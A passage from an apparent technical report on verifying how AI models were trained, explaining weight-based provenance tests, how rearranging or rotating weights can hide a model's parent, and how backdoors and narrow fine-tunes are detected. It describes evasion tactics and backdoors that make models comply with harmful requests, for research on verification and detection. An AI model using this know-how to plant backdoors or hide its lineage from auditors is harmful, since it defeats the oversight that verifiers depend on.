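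The argument fails if training treats units differently depending on their position, for example by giving each position its own learning rate. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, also breaks the simple version of the proof. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues extend the proof to cover dropout and note that language model developers now rarely use it.

The simplest version of the test measures how similar model A is to model B, for instance by the distance between their weights. It then shuffles A's units T times and measures the similarity of each copy to B. If the models are independent, the real A has no reason to be closer to B than its copies are, so its rank among them is a matter of luck. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme when the null hypothesis is true, is

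p = (1 + number of copies at least as similar to B as the real A) / (T + 1).

If the real A is more similar to the other model than all 99 shuffled copies are, p is 0.01. Earlier work had concluded that the distance between weights was an unreliable sign of descent, because some related pairs were further apart than some unrelated ones. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues found that distance worked well once they compared each pair's distance with the distances for its shuffled copies, which probably puts different pairs on a common scale.

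This version can't produce a p-value below 1/(T + 1), so a p-value of one in a million would take about a million comparisons. A second version avoids this limit by measuring how well the units of the two models line up. The distribution of scores expected by chance is known in advance, so this version needs no copies.

### An example with five units

Suppose models A and B each have a layer with five hidden units. The test computes the cosine between the incoming weights of every unit in A and every unit in B. These numbers are invented:

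| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 | B5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.93 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| A2 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.06 |
| A3 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| A4 | 0.12 | −0.02 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| A5 | 0.05 | 0.07 | −0.10 | 0.06 | 0.95 |

The test pairs each unit in A with a different unit in B so that the total cosine is as high as possible. Units 1, 2 and 5 in A pair with the same-numbered units in B. Unit 3 in A pairs with unit 4 in B, and unit 4 with unit 3, because the cosines for those pairs (0.46 + 0.52) add up to more than the cosines for the same-numbered pairs (0.41 + 0.44). In the order of A's units, the matches in B are 1, 2, 4, 3, 5.

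Spearman's rank correlation measures how close this order is to the original 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. With h units, and d standing for the gap between a unit's number and its match's number, it is

r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1)).

Here the gaps are 0, 0, 1, −1 and 0, so r = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. If the models were independent, all 120 possible orders would be equally likely. Only five score 0.9 or more: the original order and the four that swap two neighbours. The p-value is 5/120, or about 0.042. An order such as 3, 5, 1, 4, 2 would score −0.3 and give no evidence of a relationship.

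Nobody can list all the orders of 11,008 units, so the test converts r into

t = r√((h − 2)/(1 − r²))

and looks up the probability of a larger t in Student's t-distribution with h − 2 degrees of freedom. With five units this shortcut is crude, giving 0.019 where the true value is 0.042, but it becomes accurate when there are thousands.

The last step combines the layers. Anyone can shuffle the units of one layer without touching another, so under the null hypothesis the layers supply independent p-values. Fisher's method adds up their logarithms,

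X = −2(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_L),

and compares X with a chi-squared distribution with 2L degrees of freedom. Three layers that each had a p-value of 0.042 would give a combined p-value of 0.004. With 32 layers, as in Llama-7B, it would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, so weak resemblance in every layer adds up to overwhelming evidence.

The guarantee against false alarms requires only one of the two models to have had ordinary, symmetric training. A verifier could therefore shuffle a model whose history it trusts and compare it with one whose history it doesn't. An unrelated pair would still have only a 1 percent chance of a p-value of 0.01 or less, whatever the developer did to the second model.

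### Results on public models

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues tried the tests on all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture. The models' relationships were documented, and 69 of the pairs were related. The unit-matching test gave every related pair a p-value at or below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest number that standard computer arithmetic handles at full precision. For unrelated pairs, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. Llama 2 and the independently trained Amber, for instance, had a p-value of 0.36.

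One of the related models was Llemma, a mathematics model descended from Llama 2 through 750 billion further tokens of training. That is 37.5 percent of the number of tokens used to train Llama 2, and far more than ordinary post-training uses. The p-value was still at the numerical limit. Among models with 70 billion parameters, the test linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2-70B. It found no link between Llama 2-70B and Llama 3.1-70B (p = 0.57).

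Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues also checked for false alarms in a hard case. They trained two 7-billion-parameter OLMo models on the same dataset, with different initial weights and a different data order, and compared them after 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 18 billion tokens. The p-values from matching weights were between 0.64 and 0.82, so learning from the same data had not made the units line up. Eighteen billion tokens is a short run, but the guarantee against false alarms comes from the proof, which doesn't depend on the length of training.

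A verifier who compared a declared model with many public ones would still have to choose the p-value threshold carefully, because about 10 of every 1,000 unrelated models would fall below 0.01 by chance. Every related pair in the Llama study had a p-value hundreds of orders of magnitude lower than that, so the verifier could require a p-value below, say, 10⁻¹⁰ and probably miss very few real matches.

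The test can also examine parts of a model separately. StripedHyena-Nous-7B borrowed some of its layers from Mistral-7B. In the first block, the p-value for one attention matrix was about 10⁻¹⁸⁹, while two of the three MLP matrices had p-values of 0.52 and 0.72, which give no evidence of a match. So a developer who reused only part of an existing model could still leave a clear match in that part.

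Comparing outputs is less reliable than comparing weights. CodeLlama, a programming model made from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 in its next-token predictions than the unrelated Amber did, so a simple comparison of outputs would have wrongly picked Amber as the relative. More careful output tests do better. The one Li, Zeng and colleagues used as a first screening step before their witness method identified 146 of 160 true parent-descendant pairs, with one false alarm among 2,400 unrelated pairs. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) presents exact tests that don't need the suspect model's weights, but they require a record of the order of the other model's training data.

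### Traces of the initial weights

Two models can be related without either descending from the other's trained weights, if both started from the same random initial weights. A developer fixes those initial weights by choosing a seed, the number that starts the random number generator. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model twice from one seed. Such runs are not bit-identical even with the same code and settings, and a separate probe found that they diverge at the first step. The cosine similarity between the two finished models' weights was 0.110, compared with 0.0004 for two models from different seeds.

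The matching test would probably detect a cosine of 0.110. Two random lists of 2,048 numbers, a typical width for models of this size, usually have a cosine of about 0.02, and the largest of 8,000 such cosines would be about 0.08. If the resemblance were spread evenly over the units, most units would still match their true counterparts. So a verifier can't assume that a match means one model was built from the other, because two developers who ran the same public code with the same default seed might get a match even if neither copied anything.

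The initial weights also affect how a model behaves. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed random text to untrained models and found that they predicted some tokens far more often than others. One untrained model with 1.2 billion parameters predicted the same token for 10.2 percent of inputs, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000. With another seed, it predicted a different token most often. The MLPs cause this bias because their activation functions treat positive and negative signals differently, which pushes the internal representations of unrelated inputs towards a common direction determined by the random weights. Attention, which combines information from different tokens, amplifies the effect by averaging.

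Li, Tong and colleagues turned this bias into a test called SeedPrint. It feeds the same random inputs to two models and finds the positions in the last hidden layer that have the highest average values in both. At each of these positions, it checks whether the two models' values rise and fall together across the inputs. It compares these correlations with those from random matrices and treats a p-value below 0.01 as showing a common origin. Unlike the shuffling test's p-value, this one is not guaranteed to be exact, because the random matrices only imitate unrelated models.

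SeedPrint linked each of four small models, trained on about 10 billion tokens, to its own initial weights and not to those of the others, although all four had seen the same data in the same order. It also identified the true descendant after further training on computer code, where four rival methods failed to do so. But the evidence weakens with more training. The p-value was about 10⁻⁹⁶ for Vicuna, which had 370 million tokens of training after Llama 2. For CodeLlama, after 500 billion tokens, it was 0.002, not far below the threshold.

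A developer could declare its seed and initialization code, and the verifier could regenerate the initial weights and run SeedPrint against the finished model. But in the invented case, the mark would have to last through 30 trillion tokens, 60 times as many as in CodeLlama's additional training. Li, Tong and colleagues tested no model above 7 billion parameters. If the mark did last, the test would confirm which weights the run started from. The developer has no reason to lie about that, since the declared and hidden versions of its training start from the same weights.

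Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that subliminal learning is not a reliable test of whether two models began from the same weights. In subliminal learning, a "student" model picks up a trait, such as a preference for an animal, from a "teacher" model's apparently unrelated output. Researchers have suspected that shared initial weights explain the effect. In the Pythia models, it was strongest within a single model but still occurred between models with different initial weights. In the OLMo-based models, it was typically larger between pairs that shared only their training corpus than between pairs that shared only their initial weights. A verifier who treated the effect as proof of common origin could therefore accuse the wrong developer.

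### Lineage scores and their baselines

Other methods score how related two models are and compare that score with what unrelated models normally get. The comparison matters because unrelated models can score high enough to impress most readers. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B on one feature of their weights. Huawei denied that it had derived its model from Alibaba's. Bin Adil and Aamir recount that people argued over the number for days before they saw it compared with the range for unrelated pairs, roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

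*Training Leaves Traces* scores two models by comparing products of their weight matrices after removing the pattern that all trained models share. The official chat version of Llama 2 scored 0.995 against Llama 2, and CodeLlama scored 0.336. Seven independently trained models with the same dimensions scored 0.0004 or less. The method uses the highest score among n unrelated models as its threshold, which can guarantee a p-value of at most 1/(n + 1).

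With seven unrelated models, that guarantee is only 1/8. The gap between 0.336 and 0.0004 is far more persuasive than this suggests, but turning it into a smaller probability would take more independent models of the same design, and fine-tunes of the existing seven wouldn't count. A verifier might have no such independent models for a new commercial architecture. The exact test avoids this problem because it makes its own comparison set by shuffling the model.

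Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, combines four measurements of the weights into a probability that one model descends from another. It reports a match only at 0.90 or above and labels scores from 0.50 up to 0.90 suggestive. They chose these cautious thresholds because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed match. On 13 models with documented parents, modelDNA picked the right parent from eight candidates every time. The highest score among 107 unrelated pairs was 0.66.

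A test that raises no false alarms in 107 pairs could still have a true false-alarm rate of nearly 3 percent. That figure treats each pair as a separate trial, but the same models appear in many pairs, so the true rate could be higher. Bin Adil and Aamir fitted the probabilities to synthetic examples and say users should trust the rankings more than the exact values. A result of 0.94 therefore doesn't mean that the developer has a 6 percent chance of being innocent. They describe a positive result as "statistically consistent with derivation", and it would be sensible for a verifier's report to claim no more than that.

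### What a match would tell a verifier

An independence test is most useful against the claim that a developer trained a model from scratch. Suppose the invented developer had started from a public model with 100 billion parameters, already trained on 15 trillion tokens, and declared only the 10 trillion tokens it had added. The inherited training took 9 × 10²⁴ operations and the declared training 6 × 10²⁴. If the rule counts both, the total is 1.5 × 10²⁵, which exceeds the limit of 10²⁵. A tiny p-value from a test comparing the declared model with the public one would refute the claim that the developer trained from scratch, provided the verifier had ruled out a shared seed.

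The test can also expose a false predecessor, such as a checkpoint from an unrelated, smaller run that a developer might hand over because its records are clean. If that checkpoint were the parent, the p-value should be tiny, as it was for all 69 related pairs. Ordinary post-training would be very unlikely to explain a value such as 0.4. But a high p-value never proves independence, so the verifier should ask the developer for an explanation before calling the checkpoint false.

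A developer who claims to have trained from scratch wants a high p-value, and can get one by reordering the hidden units after training, which hides the match without changing the model's outputs. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues offer a second test that is more robust to this but lacks the first test's exact guarantee. A developer who submits a false predecessor wants a low p-value, and reordering an unrelated model's units won't produce one except by luck. But passing the test shows only that the checkpoint is related to the declared model. It could be an ancestor, a descendant, or a sibling from another run with the same initial weights.

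These tests would not catch the original lie about the number of tokens, because the developer's real checkpoint from 10 trillion tokens is a true ancestor of the finished model. The verifier also can't use the p-value to measure how much further training a model had. The p-values for Vicuna and Llemma against Llama 2 both reached the numerical limit, although Llemma had about 2,000 times as much further training. The score in *Training Leaves Traces* falls as training continues, but the verifier couldn't use it or the weight cosine to tell how many tokens were missing.

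These tests don't detect distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate an existing one's outputs. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues count a distilled model as independent if it began from fresh random weights. In *Training Leaves Traces*, distilled models scored about 0.002 against their teachers, no higher than unrelated models did. A developer could use most of its computation to train a secret teacher and declare only the student. Because the student's weights don't derive from the teacher's, the verifier would need evidence about the training data or the chips to discover the teacher.

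Fine-tuning is routine, and an honest developer's fine-tuned model should also match its parent. The 69 related pairs in the Llama study came from ordinary public models. A match with a declared parent supports the declaration. A match is evidence against the developer only when it contradicts a specific claim in the declaration, such as that the model has no parent or has a different one.

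## Can the link still be found after the weights have been rearranged?

A developer can defeat the exact tests by reordering a finished model's hidden units, a change nobody would notice by using the model. Newer tests can still find the link in most of the cases researchers have tried. If a newer test finds a link that an order-sensitive test misses, the difference in results may be evidence that someone rearranged the weights.

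### Why rearranging works

Each hidden unit in a Llama-type MLP has three sets of weights. The unit applies its gate weights g and its up weights u to the layer's input x, passes the gate result through an activation function σ, and multiplies the two results. Its down weights d determine what the product adds to the layer's output. With h units, the output is

σ(g₁·x)(u₁·x)d₁ + … + σ(g_h·x)(u_h·x)d_h.

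A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so a developer can move a unit anywhere in the list as long as its three sets of weights move together. Rescaling works because u and d multiply each other, so doubling u and halving d leaves the product the same. Similar changes exist for attention and for the representation that one layer passes to the next, with a change to one matrix canceling a change to another.

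Suppose a toy layer has two inputs, two outputs and two hidden units, with no gates. Unit 1 has input weights (1, 2) and output weights (3, 1). Unit 2 has input weights (0, 1) and output weights (2, −1). Listed in order, the input weights are 1, 2, 0, 1. Swapping the units changes the list to 0, 1, 1, 2. The layer still computes the same thing, but the cosine between the two lists is only 0.67. In a layer with 11,008 units, a random shuffle leaves one unit in its place on average, and the cosine falls close to zero.

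*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* measured how much rearrangement weakens a direct comparison of weights. It compared rearranged copies of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with their originals, so a perfect method would have scored 1. Reordering only the MLP units cut the cosine similarity between the weights to 0.59 for Qwen and 0.37 for Llama. Reordering the attention and the shared representation as well cut it to 0.09 and 0.04, compared with an average of 0.03 for unrelated models.

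Rearranging the weights also hides a late fine-tune from a verifier who subtracts the model's weights from those of its true parent. Two sets of weights with equal length and a cosine near zero differ by about 1.41 times that length, far more than an ordinary fine-tune moves them. The verifier would have to put the units back in order before looking for the fine-tune in the difference.

### Matching the units twice

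The robust test from Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues doesn't use the units' original positions. The verifier runs the same text through both models and records two numbers for every hidden unit at every token, the result of its gate weights and the result of its up weights. The verifier then pairs the units of model A with those of model B twice, as in the exact test, once using only the gate results and once using only the up results. It measures the Spearman correlation between the two pairings and combines the layers as before.

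If the models are related, the gate and up pairings should both match each unit in A to its true counterpart in B, wherever that counterpart now sits. Otherwise, both pairings are arbitrary and would agree only by chance. For example, the order 3, 5, 1, 4, 2 gave no evidence of a relationship on the exact test. But if the gate and up results, matched separately, both produce that order, the correlation between the two is 1. Random orders of five units have a 1 in 120 chance of reaching that correlation.

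The test assumes that nobody can keep the model's outputs the same while reordering the gate weights differently from the up weights. Zhu and colleagues conjecture this but haven't proved it. The test lacks the exact test's guarantee, so its scores can be treated as p-values only to the extent that they behave like p-values in experiments.

Among 21 public Llama-type models, the scores of the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, while every related pair scored at or below the numerical limit of 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸. The results are slightly less reassuring for two OLMo models trained on the same data from different initial weights. Their score was 0.81 after 100 million tokens, then 0.44, 0.34 and finally 0.027 after 18 billion. This may be chance, since four independent random scores would include one that low about 10 percent of the time. But without a proof that scores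 for unrelated models stay evenly spread, it would be worth checking that the score doesn't keep falling over a longer run.

Zhu and colleagues also tried to break the link by retraining the MLP layers of Vicuna, a fine-tune of Llama 2. They gave one layer at a time new random weights and trained it for 10,000 steps to reproduce the old layer's outputs. Compared with Llama 2, 30 of the 32 retrained layers still scored below 10⁻³²⁰. The weakest score, about 10⁻²⁶, came from a layer that had failed to learn the old outputs well. The researchers didn't retrain all the layers of one model together, which would be a harder test.

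The method can also compare models of different sizes. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B, which means removing parts of it. The test traced each of the smaller model's 28 layers to a specific layer among the larger model's 32. For the even smaller Llama 3.2-1B, it traced 13 of 16 layers.

### Multiplying the matrices

*Training Leaves Traces* gets round the order of the units without matching them. For each block of the model, its method multiplies the MLP's output matrix by its input matrix (in a Llama-type model, the down and up matrices):

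M = W_out W_in.

Every hidden unit contributes its output weights times its input weights, and M is the sum of these contributions. Reordering the units doesn't change the sum, and rescaling a unit doesn't change its contribution. In the toy layer, M has the rows (3, 8) and (1, 1) whichever unit comes first.

The next step removes what all trained models have in common. Models of this kind add each block's output to its input, so a block has to learn only a correction to what it receives. Probably for this reason, training builds up a multiple of the identity matrix in M, with the same number all along the diagonal. The method subtracts it:

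R = M − (tr(M)/n) I,

where tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries, n is the number of rows and I is the identity matrix. In the toy layer, this takes 2 off each diagonal entry and leaves the rows (1, 8) and (1, −1). The lineage score is the average cosine between the remainders of corresponding blocks. In small GPT-2-style models, the subtraction cut the average similarity of independently trained models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

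In four pairs of public models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each a base model and its chat or instruction-tuned version, shuffling the tuned model's hidden units changed the lineage score by less than 10⁻⁷. The plain weight cosine lost more than 93 percent of its signal under the same shuffling.

The controlled experiments were much smaller. One used 52 pairs of simple networks with 16 blocks, and the other used 45 pairs of GPT-2-style models with 30 million parameters, derived from only three held-out originals. In both, the score separated descendants from non-descendants perfectly, before and after shuffling. In the simple networks, it also did so after shuffling, rescaling and a little more fine-tuning in succession. Among the GPT-2-style models, descendants scored at least 0.855, with the lowest score coming from one with 70 percent of its weights pruned, and non-descendants scored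 at most 0.004.

The two models must have the same number of layers and the same width, so this method couldn't have compared Llama 3.2-3B with its parent. It may also be easier to evade than the paper suggests. Rotating the representation that passes between layers would destroy the score, and Zhu and colleagues prove that this can be done without changing the outputs of Llama-type models. *Training Leaves Traces* says the outputs would change because these models scale each dimension separately, but the proof shows that the neighbouring matrices can absorb this scaling. Zhu and colleagues' robust test still found the link after such a rotation.

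### Singular values and trajectories

Other recent fingerprints summarize a model with numbers that rearranging can't change. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) multiplies the query and key matrices that control attention and keeps the largest singular values and eigenvalues from the first eight layers. Reordering the dimensions of a matrix doesn't change its singular values, and fine-tuning barely changes them. Rearranging a model with 1.3 billion parameters moved its fingerprint by 0.0049, while the threshold for calling two models unrelated is 24. But the margin between related and unrelated models is narrow. One pruned descendant of Llama 2 was at a distance of 23.3 from the original, and the nearest unrelated model was at 34.5.

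The fingerprint in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* follows 200 short texts through the model. It records how far each layer moves the internal representation, how this changes from one layer to the next, and how far the representation is from its starting point. These are all lengths, so reordering the dimensions doesn't change them. The score stayed at about 0.997 under every kind of reordering, and with a threshold of 0.5 it classified all 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs correctly. The fingerprint can also be used to compare models with different numbers of layers.

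Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *FNF*, look for groups of units that become active together, reasoning that rearranging units doesn't change which ones respond to the same input. Their method also finds strong similarity between Qwen models of different sizes. This similarity may reflect a shared training recipe as much as shared weights, so it would be risky to treat it as evidence that one model descends from another.

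Developers who know which fingerprint a verifier will use may be able to weaken it.

### When the tests disagree

If an order-sensitive test finds no link between two models but a test robust to rearrangement finds a strong one, someone probably rearranged the weights after training. None of these papers treats such a disagreement as evidence of concealment, but their results support the inference. Ordinary training changes a unit's weights but doesn't change the unit's position. Llemma's units, for example, still lined up with Llama 2's after long further training.

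The best support comes from an experiment in which Zhu and colleagues applied a combination of function-preserving changes to Llama 2 and two of its fine-tunes. The table gives the scores of these and other models against the original Llama 2.

| Model | Order-sensitive test | Robust test |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna (fine-tune) | at most 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ | at most 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ |
| AmberChat (unrelated) | 0.46 | 0.94 |
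| OpenLLaMA (unrelated) | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Llama 2, rearranged | 0.52 | at most 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ |
| Vicuna, rearranged | 0.69 | at most 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ |
| Nous-Hermes (fine-tune), rearranged | 0.77 | at most 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ |

The order-sensitive scores here come from weights. A version based on activations also missed the link, giving 0.24 to 0.86 for the three rearranged models. None of the 69 ordinary related pairs showed this disagreement. However, there were only three rearranged models, all from one family. The largest model rearranged in the experiments with the robust test, the lineage score, the singular values or the trajectories had 8 billion parameters, compared with 100 billion in the invented case.

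A verifier also needs a robust test that very rarely links unrelated models, because a false match would look exactly like concealment. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* tested an earlier method, REEF, which compares internal representations and withstands reordering almost perfectly. At the usual threshold, REEF labelled all 672 unrelated pairs as related. An order-sensitive test would correctly have found no link in those pairs, so a verifier who combined the two tests would have accused every developer of rearranging a stolen model.

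The Vicuna retraining experiment suggests another explanation. The new layers started from fresh random weights, so nothing would have put their units in Llama 2's order, yet the robust test matched them. A developer who rebuilt layers to imitate old ones, perhaps to make the model smaller, could therefore produce the disagreement without rearranging anything. The safer conclusion is that someone either rearranged the weights or rebuilt parts of the model to imitate the other one, neither of which happens in an ordinary fine-tune.

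Pruning can produce a similar pattern. For models pruned from Llama 2, the weight cosine fell to between 0.02 and 0.03, while the trajectory score stayed at 0.88 or higher. The verifier would at least notice a change, because the pruned models are visibly smaller. It could also examine the robust test's pairing. If pruning only deleted units, the remaining units would still be in their original order, with gaps, whereas a shuffle would scatter them. If the pruning tool sorted units by importance before cutting, the result would be harder to distinguish from a deliberate shuffle.

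Plain quantization shouldn't cause a disagreement, since it rounds each weight without moving it. In *Training Leaves Traces*, quantized copies of the small GPT-2-style models scored 0.999 or higher against their parents. The verifier may need to unpack the weights first, because some quantized files store them in a form that can't be compared directly. A more serious problem is that some methods rotate or reorder weights before rounding them, to reduce the rounding error. A model quantized this way could produce the same disagreement even if nobody meant to disguise it, and none of these papers ran the tests together on such a model.

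Converting a model between software libraries can also change the layout of its attention matrices. A converter would normally apply the same fixed pattern to every layer and would not need to shuffle the MLP units, so conversion would not easily explain a different random order in each layer. Merging could also explain reordered units, because Re-Basin, a method for combining separately trained models, reorders one model's units to line up with the other's.

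A low weight cosine is weak evidence by itself, partly because researchers get very different values for the same models. For WizardMath, a fine-tune of Llama 2, *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* reports a cosine of 0.9996 with its parent, while Zhang and colleagues quote 0.025 from earlier work. For CodeLlama, the two figures are 0.53 and 0.01. Gaps this large probably come from how the researchers loaded or aligned the weights. A verifier should run its order-sensitive test on known relatives with the same software before treating a missing link as suspicious.

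If the disagreement survives these checks, the verifier still has to work out which model was rearranged, because the tests show only that the two orders differ. When the reference checkpoint is a public model, the verifier can compare it with its other descendants. If they all have the same order as the checkpoint and the declared model doesn't, the declared model was rearranged. The developer can then name the tool that did it, and the verifier can run that tool on an earlier copy of the weights to see whether it produces the same kind of reordering. A random shuffle doesn't make a model better, cheaper or faster, so it would be harder to explain than an undeclared fine-tune.

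If the developer in the invented case had secretly started from a public model, the disagreement would suggest that it had tried to hide the parent. Rearranging would be less useful if the developer had handed over its own checkpoint from 10 trillion tokens into training, since it would want that checkpoint to match. But it might rearrange the final model to break the link with a later snapshot captured from its chips. A robust test could still find that link if the snapshot held enough of the model. A slice of one layer might not be enough for either the double matching or the matrix product.

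Finding the link may also let the verifier recover the weight difference. The robust test matches each unit in one model to its counterpart in the other, so the verifier can reorder the units, correct any rescaling by comparing matched units, and subtract one model's weights from the other's. Rotations are harder to undo. Zhu and colleagues tried to find the rotation that best aligned two models' weights, but they considered the procedure unreliable because it also aligned independent models. After a rotation, a verifier might prove that two models are related but still be unable to isolate how the last 10 billion tokens of training changed the weights.

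## What have tests on backdoors and erased knowledge shown about finding hidden fine-tunes?

The published experiments most similar to a disguising fine-tune come from research on backdoors and unlearning. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a model's input contains a secret trigger, such as an odd word. Unlearning is fine-tuning that tries to make a model lose its knowledge of a topic. Researchers fine-tune a model to hide something, then test whether an auditor could find the trace. Many of these tests have found it, but usually with advantages that someone verifying a model's training history would lack.

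### Catching a backdoor in use

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtract the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's. Each layer has two matrices whose outputs it adds to the model's running internal representation of the text. For each of these matrices, they keep the 20 strongest output directions of the weight difference. Their method, WeightWatch, then monitors the model while people use it. Over tens of thousands of ordinary conversations, it records the highest and lowest cosine similarity between each direction and the model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it reads and writes. It flags any later input that produces a value outside the recorded range.

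If the nth conversation is an ordinary one, the chance that it raises a false alarm is at most about 2t/n, where t is the number of directions. This is because its value along each direction is equally likely to hold any rank among the n so far, so it sets a new high or a new low with probability 2/n. For 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations, the bound is 4 percent. The measured rates in the backdoor experiments were below 1 percent.

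Zhong and Raghunathan tried nine ways of planting a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. WeightWatch flagged 93 to 100 percent of the triggered responses in eight of them and 67 percent in the ninth, a LoRA fine-tune with three alternative triggers. Zhong and Raghunathan suspected that two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were too common in ordinary conversations. When they used rarer words, the share flagged before the model began to answer rose from 27 to 53 percent, but the overall share rose only from 67 to 70 percent.

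The method works much less reliably without the original model. When Zhong and Raghunathan took the directions from the final weights alone, the method flagged 7, 100, 45, 43 and 100 percent of triggered responses in five models, with false alarms on about 10 percent of ordinary inputs. When they used the difference between the final and original weights, it flagged at least 99 percent in all five. They attribute the gap to randomness left over from the models' initial weights, which subtracting the original weights removes.

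The backdoors in the fully fine-tuned models matured around training step 250, but WeightWatch already flagged every triggered prompt in six models saved at step 100. It was probably detecting that the fine-tuning data contained the trigger, whether or not the trigger did anything yet, so it may not be responding to the harmful behaviour itself. Detecting the trigger this way would still help a verifier looking for undeclared training, but would reveal little about what the training was for.

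### Reading a backdoor from the weights

WeightWatch flags inputs, so it can't catch a backdoor until someone uses the trigger. Other methods examine the model itself. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) summarised each LoRA fine-tune with 20 numbers, five for each of four attention matrices. These numbers describe the singular values of the fine-tune's weight difference and related properties. A simple classifier using them separated poisoned fine-tunes from benign ones with 100 percent accuracy on three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters.

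A classifier like this has to learn from labelled examples, and Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives their number as 400 benign and 100 poisoned fine-tunes for each of the three models. Khilar also cites a weight-based detector whose AUC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect ranking) fell from 1.00 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 0.65 on a 7-billion-parameter one.

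Khilar's own method needs no poisoned examples and tries to name the trigger. The idea is that training a model to react to one token should change the early-layer matrices in a way that acts on that token far more than on others. Let x(k) be what a matrix normally receives when the input is token k, measured on the original model. The size of the fine-tune's effect on that token is

s(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖,

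the length of the vector that results when the weight difference acts on x(k).

Ranking tokens by s(k) hardly works, because every fine-tune of the same original tends to affect the same tokens most. For two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the correlation between the scores was 0.78. Khilar therefore measures s(k) for several clean fine-tunes as well and converts each token's score into

z(k) = (s(k) − clean mean for k) / (clean standard deviation for k).

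In an invented example, the suspect's s is 10 for "the" and 3 for "ledger". Clean fine-tunes average 9 for "the", with a standard deviation of 2, so its z is only 0.5. They average 1 for "ledger", with a standard deviation of 0.2, so its z is 10 and "ledger" becomes the leading candidate. One of Khilar's actual triggers was "Quartz ledger:", and the method picked "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

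Khilar fixed the procedure in advance and ran it on new triggers in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top candidate was one of the trigger's tokens. In an earlier test, the standardised score found the trigger in all three cases, while the raw score found it in none. The clean fine-tunes didn't have to be for the same task as the suspect model. But none of the models in these tests had more than about half a billion parameters, and a developer who knew the statistic could suppress it without weakening the backdoor.

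The trace is also separate from the mechanism that makes the backdoor work. When Khilar restored every weight that the method examines to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97 percent of the time. In another model, later training had destroyed the backdoor, but the method still ranked the trigger first. A trace in the weights can therefore outlast the behaviour that came with it, which is encouraging for a verifier who examines a model only after further training.

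Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared methods based on weights, activations and outputs on the same five backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter model. One backdoor made the model bring up whales whenever the prompt contained a certain string. Each strong direction of the weight difference is something a layer now adds to the model's internal representation, and the researchers estimated which words it makes more likely. Their best way of estimating this ranked "whale" first among 72,558 candidates. It also put a relevant word in the top ten for 11 of the 12 versions of the backdoors.

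They also trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. No method ranked whale words highly in the whale control. But for a LoRA backdoor that switched off refusals, words such as "illegal" and "harmful" ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. Those words showed that the fine-tune concerned refusals, which was also true of the harmless control. Without the control, the ranking would have looked like a successful detection.

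Petrowitsch and colleagues found that backdoors built to evade one family of detection methods could still be detected with another. Comparing outputs and activations missed the backdoor when the model had been trained to behave normally on ordinary text, and comparing weights missed it when the weights had been rearranged. They conclude that an auditor should run both kinds of test, since no single method worked against both evasions. They didn't try combining the evasions in one model.

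Cryptographers have proved that, in some kinds of network, someone can plant a backdoor that no efficient auditor could find, even with access to all the weights. But Khilar points out that the proofs assume an adversary constructs the weights by design, which doesn't happen in ordinary fine-tuning on data.

### Traces of narrow training

A narrow fine-tune can also be detectable in a model's activations on text about other topics. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning. They averaged the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated this average difference into words, and also added it to the model's activations while it generated text. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes,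 the translation included words such as "culinary", and adding the difference made the model write recipes in response to unrelated requests.

To check that they weren't reading too much into such results, the researchers gave the results to an AI agent that didn't know what the fine-tuning was about. Across 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, the agent identified the broad subject of the fine-tune for 91 percent. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39 percent, even with 50 questions. The first agent earned high grades on the details for 30 percent of the models, compared with 1 percent for the chatting agent.

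The reference checkpoint didn't have to be recent. In ten cases, Minder and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with the version from before chat training, and the agent did about equally well, even though the difference then also included all the developer's ordinary post-training. Evidently, a narrow fine-tune at the end of training affected these texts more than the much broader chat training before it.

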